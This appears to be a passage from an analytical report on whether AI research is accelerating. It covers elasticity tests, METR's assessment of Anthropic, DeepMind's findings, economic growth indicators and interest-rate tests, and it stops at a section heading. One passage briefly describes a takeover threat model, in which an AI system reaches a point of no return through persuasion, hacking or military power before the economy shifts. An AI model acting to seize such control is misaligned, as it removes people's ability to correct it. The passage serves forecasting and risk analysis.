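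Cunningham and colleagues set the first elasticity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The ratio of these growth rates equals the return to research only while progress is steady. For the third elasticity, they compare models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the computing power used to train them. They count each ECI point as one unit on a logarithmic scale of capability, which gives an elasticity of 6.5. On this estimate, doubling the computing power adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

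They have almost no direct evidence about the second elasticity, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

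The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the power 16 is about 4. This is 0.087 on the logarithmic scale that the test uses, so the product of the three elasticities is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

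Research effort has had to triple each year just to keep algorithmic progress steady, and by the same numbers, better AI supplies only part of that growth. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it adds about 7 ECI points, and at 9% per point the better AI multiplies research effort by about 1.9. The rest still has to come from people and computing power.

### How firm the verdict is

The 9% is the weakest number in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The gain applies only to people's work, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold.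 That reduces the 9% to 3% per point and the product to 0.19.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and the test depends on the effect of the next point. The last few points may have helped research far more than the first few, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped it more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the second elasticity from spending. They multiply the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by a factor for the value of better AI relative to more AI, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, the share would have to be just over half to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even a share of 100% would fall slightly short. No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six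 months, but that share must have started at 1% or less and may still be small.

The threshold itself depends on how quickly algorithms and research effort grow. The table keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per ECI point | Product at the estimated 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15.4% | 0.56 |
| 6 times | 3 times | 9.4% | 0.92 |
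| 10 times | 3 times | 7.3% | 1.18 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 22.5% | 0.38 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 15.4% | 0.56 |

All three rates of algorithmic progress come from published estimates. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, while the tenfold estimate covers the whole process. Using one instead of the other seems to reverse the conclusion.

However, the tenfold estimate doesn't fit the other numbers. If tenfold progress in algorithms added 6.5 × ln 10 ≈ 15 ECI points, algorithms alone would have raised the best ECI score by 15 points a year. That score has risen by about 14 points a year, and some of the rise must have come from more computing power.

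We can avoid this contradiction by dividing the 14 points between algorithms and computing power. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and the computing power used for training grows fivefold, algorithms account for about 8 of the 14 points. At 9% per point, those 8 points only double research effort each year, and the product is 0.65. For the product to reach 1, algorithms would have to account for almost 13 of the 14 points.

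That would be possible if training compute has grown much less than outsiders think. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of it are uncertain for models released since 2024. The product would be 0.83 if algorithms supplied three quarters of the 14 points, and 1.10 if they supplied all of them. The conclusion could therefore change only if algorithms account for nearly all the progress or AI helps research more than the survey suggests.

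### Evidence beyond the calculation

Cunningham and colleagues also list evidence that the calculation leaves out. In favour of acceleration, they cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite a 2025 forecasting study on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. These forecasts show that the idea of acceleration was taken seriously, but they aren't independent evidence that it is true.

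The best evidence against acceleration comes from a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human experts' improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. Cunningham compares the agents to apple pickers who quickly take everything within reach. If the same is true of AI research in general, running more copies of the same agents will add little, and progress will depend on making the agents more capable.

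Computing power could also be a bottleneck. The calculation assumes that better algorithms can replace it, but Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many algorithmic improvements help most in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic quality. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising algorithmic quality to 1,000 changes nothing until computing power grows. Improvements that depend on scale may be common only because companies expected to have more computing power each year. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for improvements that work at a fixed scale.

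### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

Even if the product were above 1, the acceleration could be limited to certain skills. To improve algorithms, AI needs only the narrow capabilities used in that research, not the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI could keep getting faster at improving training code while making only ordinary progress at managing a business or caring for patients.

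Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend to mathematics and most programming, where a computer can check the results, so it might look dramatic on an index made up largely of such tasks. It could also spread if, for example, an AI working on benchmarks discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. A forecaster who predicts a broad acceleration should therefore name some tasks outside mathematics and programming on which progress will accelerate, and say how long after the narrow acceleration this will happen.

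An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total to 50.5, a further gain of only 9%. Progress then stalls unless AI learns to improve the first stage too.

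Some parts of training also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on the chips uses 50% of their capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

So a laboratory could pass the three-elasticity test one year and fail it the next. To tell a spurt from a lasting acceleration, researchers would need to repeat the test over several generations of models and record which parts of training AI was improving. If nearly all the gains came from parts with little room left to improve, a spurt would be the better explanation.

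### Burtsev's reproduction number

A laboratory could also pass the test before its progress visibly accelerates. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

> *R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and *χ* is the fraction of this benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate *σ* is how quickly further improvements become harder to find. A small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if *R* is above 1, and its effect fades if *R* is below 1.

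An AI that writes excellent code may have a high *a* but a low *χ* if the code waits months for review or often fails in use. A company could therefore cross the threshold by improving its review process, without changing its AI. People can also remain involved throughout, as long as they don't hold up the work.

Hiring more people or buying more computing power doesn't change *R* in the basic model. It makes improvements arrive sooner, but it also uses up the easy ones sooner, and the two effects cancel out. So fast growth alone doesn't show that AI progress is amplifying itself.

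Just above the threshold, amplification can be extremely slow. Burtsev's example uses a feedback delay of six months, and its other settings imply that reaching AGI would take 24 years without feedback. With those settings and *R* at 1.1, a small lead would grow by less than 1% a year, too slowly for any benchmark to detect. If research were very fast, the lead would grow by 10% every six months. That is the maximum rate with a six-month delay, because each round of feedback multiplies the lead by at most *R*.

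In one of Burtsev's simulations, *R* rises slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI arrives, yet AGI still takes about 13 years instead of 24. In another, *R* never reaches 1, but AI's help still brings AGI forward by almost three years and superintelligence by about 22. Burtsev chose the settings to illustrate the mechanism, so these dates aren't forecasts. But they show that whether *R* crosses 1 is a separate question from whether AI has a large effect, so forecasters should specify which of the two they are predicting.

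Even perfect data from one company can't rule out self-amplifying progress in the industry, because laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each improvement in one leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements in the same laboratory and 0.4 in the other. Measured alone, each laboratory would fail the test because its reproduction number is below 1, but the two together would pass with a combined number of 1.1.

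### Developer trials and staff surveys

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps is to choose at random which tasks people may use it on. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers, who completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

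The trial is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but it is still useful for judging self-reports. The developers believed they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI but were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by about half. If the Anthropic engineers who reported a fourfold gain made the same error, their true gain was about 2.7-fold, and the 9% per ECI point falls to 6%. Nobody knows whether the error is similar for a tool that does speed people up.

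METR later repeated the trial with newer models. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes signs that AI now sped developers up, but the results were unreliable because some developers declined to take part or withheld some of their tasks. If they withheld the tasks for which they most wanted AI, the trial would underestimate AI's benefit. This problem will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

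Researchers have therefore relied more on surveys. In one that METR published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. The surveys covered different people, so Anthropic's higher figure could be due to better models, more suitable work, or more enthusiastic respondents. Anthropic also reported that the code its engineers merged per day had grown eightfold since 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

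Small surveys are especially weak evidence about a whole company. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk, and criticised the wording and lack of detail in the questions. It also noted that the report depended heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to automate it fully.

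A better experiment would compare two AI models rather than AI with no AI. A laboratory could randomly assign teams either an older model or one that scores ten ECI points higher. At the threshold of 15% per point, teams with the higher-scoring model should get more than four times as much research done, while at 9% they should get about 2.4 times as much done. Even a rough measure of output could distinguish between these results, and nobody would have to work without AI. The experiment would still have to run long enough to include slow work such as training runs, or it would measure only how quickly people write code.

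### What the laboratories' own data show

The most detailed evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic progress, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 staff members.

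METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace has exactly doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

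METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It is less sure that the index reflects progress in general. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

The result is still evidence against the view that AI would have little effect on AI research. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result is much weaker evidence on whether takeoff will be fast or slow, since people on both sides expect AI to help with AI research.

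A doubling also doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic's outside inputs were still growing, and METR's confidence about training compute doesn't cover staff or the computing power used for experiments and AI agents. Acceleration makes the three-elasticity test harder to apply, because dividing growth rates gives the return to research only when progress is steady. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in this conclusion.

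Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. A large gain for individuals is also compatible with a much smaller one for the company. If total research effort grows with the cube root of people's work, a 12-fold gain in that work raises the total only 2.3-fold.

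If we took the staff's answers at face value, the latest step would have doubled their productivity. That would meet the 15% threshold if the new model scored less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. This calculation is more generous than the test allows, because it treats people's productivity as all of research effort. It also shows why an average since early 2025 may miss a recent change, and why outsiders need the scores of internal models to detect one.

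Anthropic has also published a measure of how much of the work AI does. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August, and taken part in more than 90%. Neither figure measures speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with the work people still lead.

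Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research in its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model. This finding was based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work, and people chose the research directions and diagnosed training problems.

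DeepMind's own capability index, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could be chance or a real acceleration that six months of data can't confirm. A 30% increase would match the lowest figure that METR considers plausible for Anthropic, so the two reports conflict less than their headlines suggest. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

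In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the Gemini 4 models' faster releases and better performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. This may not be a reversal, because the interview covered models released after Argon, and recursive self-improvement can simply mean that AI helps to build its successors. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that Kavukcuoglu gave no details of the method, named other causes, and said there had been no sudden change. Because he gave no number, his remark is hardly evidence of how much AI has helped. An updated figure for the 92-test index would be far more useful.

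### Evidence that outsiders can't see

AI laboratories hold most of the data that the three-elasticity test needs. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest gaps are how quickly algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Data on the first two would improve the estimate of the return to research, and data on the third would help show how much AI adds to research effort.

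Some of this data would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, computing power is probably a bottleneck, and it would also limit AI systems doing the research.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures for companies, governments and independent organisations to track. Several bear directly on acceleration:

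- The distribution of computing power shows whether a company is using more of it to run AI researchers.
- Spending on computing power, as a share of all research spending, may rise as AI replaces people's work.
- Software that records how researchers spend their time can show whether they are moving from doing the work to directing and checking AI.
- Yearly gains in computing efficiency show how quickly methods are improving, though not whether AI is responsible.

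Chan and colleagues don't ask companies to publish everything. Companies could report commercially sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might release only industry totals. They also warn against relying on any single measure. The number of researchers, for example, could rise until shortly before full automation, because AI makes each person's remaining work more valuable. Continued hiring therefore wouldn't rule out that AI was automating research.

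METR's investigation depended on access to Anthropic's data. In exchange, Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the public report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removals leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

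Measurements that use only released models can also miss an acceleration. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Earlier in the year, public models had shown even less of a speed-up. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a model that scored only about one point above Anthropic's old trend. Mythos Preview, which was more capable but not generally available, scored 5.8 points above the trend, a lead of about five months at the old rate of 13.6 points a year.

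Anyone whose forecast of acceleration fails in public could say that it came true inside a laboratory, where outsiders can't see the evidence. To prevent this, a forecaster can set a date by which released models must show the gain, allowing for the usual delay before release. If a company might hold its best models back for longer, the forecaster can name an independent evaluator and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company's internal index rose by more than 25 points in a year. The company would have to agree beforehand to let the evaluator publish the answer. This would reveal almost nothing about the company's methods to competitors, but would let everyone else score the forecast.

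## What economic growth and interest rates can show

Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside AI companies, but they can look up government figures on output, productivity and investment, as well as the interest rates on government bonds. The economic figures can show whether AI has begun to transform the economy, and interest rates may show whether investors expect it to.

### Nordhaus's tests

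In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, worked out what an economy should look like as it approaches explosive growth, then checked US figures for those signs. He counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

In Nordhaus's model, firms produce goods with labour, which grows slowly, and with information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. Whether growth slows or accelerates depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. If the elasticity is below 1, the limited supply of labour slows growth. If it is above 1, production relies more and more on capital. Because the economy can produce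 capital but not workers, it can then use its output to build capital that produces still more output, and the growth rate keeps rising. In one simulation, he set the elasticity at 1.25, kept the number of workers constant and let capital improve by 10% a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years.

The model suggests six tests:

| Measure | What an approaching singularity would do | What Nordhaus found |
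|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Be above 1 | About 1, so the result is ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rise | It peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970 |
| Capital's share of national income | Rise towards 100% | It has risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | Rise faster and faster | It has fallen slowly since 1960 |
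| Information capital's share of all capital | Rise towards 100% | It is rising, but slowly |
| Productivity gains that the statistics miss | Show up in industries that use computers | No broad rise |

Two tests were weakly positive, and Nordhaus extended their trends to estimate when a singularity would arrive. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Based on the trend in information capital, a singularity was more than a century away. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

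The last test shows how to check an excuse. In a 2024 book quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, Ray Kurzweil conceded that productivity should be rising markedly if technology is causing net job losses, yet its growth has slowed since the 1990s. One excuse could be that the statistics miss the gains. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics record, the industries that use them would seem to become more productive for no recorded reason. Nordhaus looked for this and didn't find it.

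The dates are less convincing, because Nordhaus got them by extending straight lines, and a singularity is a departure from a straight line. The tests also cover only one route to explosive growth. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model although the rate of innovation never changes. The model doesn't include AI that designs better AI, the mechanism in Good's argument, so a negative result is only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion.

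### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve US indicators. Five update three of Nordhaus's tests, and the lab added the other seven. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. The ratio could rise at first if firms accumulate computers before the computers raise output much, then fall if each unit of capital later produces far more.

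In July 2026, the lab rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw nothing decisive overall. An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is higher than in 80% of simulations based on its earlier behaviour, and as strong evidence if it is higher than in 95%. By chance alone, two or three of the twelve would count as mild or strong. Six did, but the simulations assume that each indicator stayed level after 2010, so an indicator that was already rising steadily before modern AI can get a high rating just by continuing to rise.

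This explains both strong ratings, one for capital's share of income and the other for the share of software and research in business capital. The lab describes both shares as continuing a historical upward trend. Neither rating shows that AI has made the trend steeper.

Computing equipment's share of all business equipment is a weak indicator of AI takeoff. It fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered to the level of the early 2000s, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The share responds slowly to the boom in data centres because it covers all the equipment that firms have accumulated, not just recent purchases.

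Productivity is the most important indicator, but the evidence on it is mixed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade. He told Fortune (2026) that the economy was moving from investing in AI to harvesting the benefits, but that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend. His lab still rates productivity growth as neutral in its tracker.

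AI probably explains only part of the 2025 increase. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If the share rose by 3 percentage points over the whole year, AI would have had to make those additional hours over 40% more productive (1.3/3 is about 0.43) to account for all of the extra 1.3 points of productivity growth. An average gain that large is hard to believe, although some tasks speed up that much. AI could also have become more useful in the hours that already involved it.

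Total output is also growing faster than usual. The US economy grew at a 4.3% rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to the German market report *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026). At that pace output would double in about 16 years, while Christiano's slow takeoff requires it to double in four.

National totals can hide large effects on small groups. In payroll data from 25,000 US firms, the Stanford lab found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had shrunk by 3.8% a year since ChatGPT's release in the occupations most exposed to AI, and had grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Workers of that age made up only 7.4% of the sample, so the totals barely moved. Researchers disagree about the cause. A Danish study found the same age pattern, but the pattern was unrelated to whether firms encouraged the use of AI.

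### The interest-rate test

Investors try to look years ahead, so bond prices could reveal an approaching takeoff before it appears in any statistics. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) bases a test on real interest rates, or interest rates minus expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If many people expect this, lenders become scarce and real rates rise.

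The standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is:

> real rate = impatience + curvature × growth

Impatience is how strongly people prefer consuming now to consuming a year later. Curvature is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Growth is the rate at which people expect consumption per person to rise each year.

With impatience of 1%, curvature of 1 and growth of 1%, the real rate is 2%, which is fairly normal. If people expect 19% growth, which is a doubling every four years, the rate is 20%. At the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, it is 31%. The usual estimates of curvature run from 0.5 to 5, so at 19% growth the rate could be anywhere from 10.5% to 96%, and even the lowest of these is far above normal.

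An expected catastrophe also raises interest rates. People who think they may die soon have less reason to save, so a 10% yearly risk of extinction adds about 10 percentage points to the rate at which they discount the future. The interest-rate test therefore covers both beneficial and catastrophic takeoffs. Share prices are harder to interpret, because rapid growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

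Chow and colleagues checked the rule using bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which give a fairly direct measure of real rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before higher growth. Long-term growth forecasts for 89 countries were also linked to real rates. But these data come from ordinary economies, and nobody has observed how rates respond when people expect growth of 19%.

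### What today's rates allow

Real rates are high by recent standards but far below 20%. *US-Anleihen* (2026) gives real yields on 23 November 2026 of 2.58% for five-year US bonds, 2.78% for ten-year bonds and 3.19% for thirty-year bonds. The ten-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year, but it was still below its record of 4.41%, set in January 2000 during a boom in internet shares that was not followed by a takeoff.

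AI may not be the reason for the recent rise in rates. Consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier, and investors expected the US central bank to raise interest rates on 9 December, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). AI can also raise rates without anyone expecting a takeoff, because technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres.

In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March, Halperin said that markets did not seem to expect 30% growth within 20 or 30 years, at least not with much confidence. He called the test a simple gut check and said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3%.

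The words "with much confidence" matter a great deal, because the Ramsey rule gives 20% only if investors are certain of 19% growth. Suppose they think there is some chance that growth will jump from 1% to 19% in ten years' time and stay there. With impatience of 1% and curvature of 1, the real rate on a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years would be:

| Chance of explosive growth | Thirty-year real rate |
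|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 14.0% |

The rate rises slowly at first because the bond keeps its full value if the explosion doesn't happen. If it does happen, savers will be so rich that the bond's payment is worth almost nothing to them. A 50% chance of an explosion therefore cuts the bond's price roughly in half, but spread over thirty years, that adds only about 2.2 percentage points to the annual interest rate.

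On these assumptions, today's 3.19% would imply a 31% chance of explosive growth if the normal rate is 2%, but a 6% chance if it is 3%. Nobody knows the normal rate to within a percentage point, so we can't use thirty-year bonds to determine whether investors share Christiano's one-in-three estimate for fast takeoff or think the idea is absurd. The bonds do show that investors aren't nearly certain of explosive growth.

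Ten-year bonds are a better test of an early takeoff. If investors saw a one-in-three chance of 19% growth starting two years from now, and the normal rate were 2%, the ten-year rate would be about 4.9%. The actual rate of 2.78% implies a chance of about 10%.

### Objections to the test

Investors may be wrong. In the online post that first presented the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that low long-term rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets were radically underestimating it. Low rates alone can't show which. But anyone who thinks markets are underestimating it is also predicting that rates will jump when investors catch up, and can bet on this by selling long-term bonds, whose prices would collapse. The test works even if ordinary savers don't foresee transformative AI, as long as bond traders do.

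If people think AI might make them either much richer or much poorer, they may save more as a precaution. This lowers interest rates and can offset the rise that an expected boom would cause. In the version of the rule that allows for this, with curvature of 1, the rate falls by half the variance of growth. To cancel the effect of raising expected growth from 1% to 19%, the variance would have to be 0.36, a standard deviation of 60 percentage points a year. Precautionary saving could easily offset the effect of a modest acceleration on rates, but only extraordinary uncertainty would completely offset the effect of explosive growth.

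The rule also assumes that extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. Inventions could prevent this by constantly giving people new things to want. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". If people care only about having more than their neighbours, a boom that enriches everyone equally wouldn't discourage saving either. Neither objection applies to the risk of extinction, which would still raise rates.

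If most of the gains from AI go to a few owners of AI companies, and they save most of the money, the extra saving could push interest rates down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds the opposite effect. In its model, the wealth people hold when AI arrives determines how much AI labour they will control, and competition for that wealth raises one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. Inequality could therefore cause interest rates to understate or overstate expectations of a takeoff.

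### How bonds respond to new AI models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied how rates changed when companies released new models, using 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Under the Ramsey rule, long-term yields should have risen if each release made investors expect faster growth.

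Instead, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with other dates and found that such large falls were unlikely to be due to chance.

Under a simple model like the one behind the Ramsey rule, the average release either lowered investors' expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability they assigned to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd response to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors expect faster growth, but the gains may go to wealthy savers or higher tax revenue may make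 government bonds safer. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points would add up to 3 points, yet by March 2026 the thirty-year real rate was at its highest in 20 to 25 years. The falls therefore can't have been both permanent and separate, unless something else was raising rates even faster. The study is good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it also weakens the interest-rate test, because if good news about AI can lower yields, a low yield no longer clearly shows that investors doubt a takeoff.

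### Could the decisive events come before output moves?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. He thinks the point of no return matters most, after which people can no longer change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. An AI system, or a group that controls one, might reach that point through research, persuasion, hacking or military power while the economy still looked normal. Growth might explode afterwards, but that would be too late to serve as a warning.

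Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms but not at the broader work that determines its effect on the economy. If this happened, we could learn little from economic output about how fast AI research was moving.

Output is also a late signal. AI revenue is only about 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, and we counted all of it as new output, it would add about 0.2 points to world growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third. By the third year, growth would have risen from 3% to about 5%, which a strong recovery from a recession could also produce. The increase would become hard to explain without AI only in the fourth year, when AI would add about 5 points.

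Gradualists can accept that economic output isn't what ultimately matters and still expect its growth to accelerate before an AI could overpower humanity. An AI with that ability would be extremely good at research, planning and persuasion, and companies would pay a great deal for a system half as good. Christiano expects competition to bring those weaker systems into use. By the time anyone could build the stronger system, the economy would already be growing rapidly, and other people would have powerful AI to defend themselves with.

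The disagreement is over how long businesses take to adopt a new system compared with how long AI takes to go from very useful to decisive. Economic output will rise before AI becomes decisive if adoption takes one year and the improvement takes four, but not if adoption takes three years and the improvement takes six months. Output is therefore a useful warning only if takeoff is fairly slow, and people can't rely on normal growth to rule out a fast one.

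### Which forecasts ordinary growth counts against

Ordinary growth counts most against the claim that AI is already transforming the whole economy, but it also counts against slow-takeoff forecasts with early dates. Suppose a gradualist predicted that world output would double over the four years from 2027 to 2030. If output grows by only 5% in 2027, it will have to grow by about 24% a year for the next three years for the forecast to come true. The same 5% would be almost no evidence against a gradualist forecast that puts the doubling in the 2040s.

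If takeoff will be fast, growth should be ordinary beforehand, so ordinary growth figures can slightly favour fast takeoff over gradual takeoff. Suppose a gradualist had given a 10% chance that world growth would exceed 5% by now, and a believer in fast takeoff had given 2%. Since it hasn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.1 in favour of fast takeoff. Sceptics of any explosion also expected ordinary growth, so the figures support their view about as much and can't separate fast takeoff from no takeoff.

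Interest rates can help test a forecast only if it gives explosive growth a high probability of arriving soon. Someone who is 90% sure of explosive growth within ten years disagrees sharply with bond investors and should explain what they have missed. Someone who gives it a 10% chance has no such disagreement to explain. Neither growth data nor interest rates can test a conditional forecast, such as that superintelligence will follow within a year of fully automated AI research, until that research is automated.

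## When a plateau counts against a forecast

If AI progress stalled before a takeoff began, sceptics would say that AI had reached its limits, and people who expect a takeoff would say that the stall was temporary. The second answer can be reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, expect progress to come in spurts, so anyone who accepts their model should expect some flat periods. But someone willing to wait forever can call any stall temporary, so the claim is testable only if forecasters say beforehand how long a temporary stall is likely to last.

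### What makes a hedge fair

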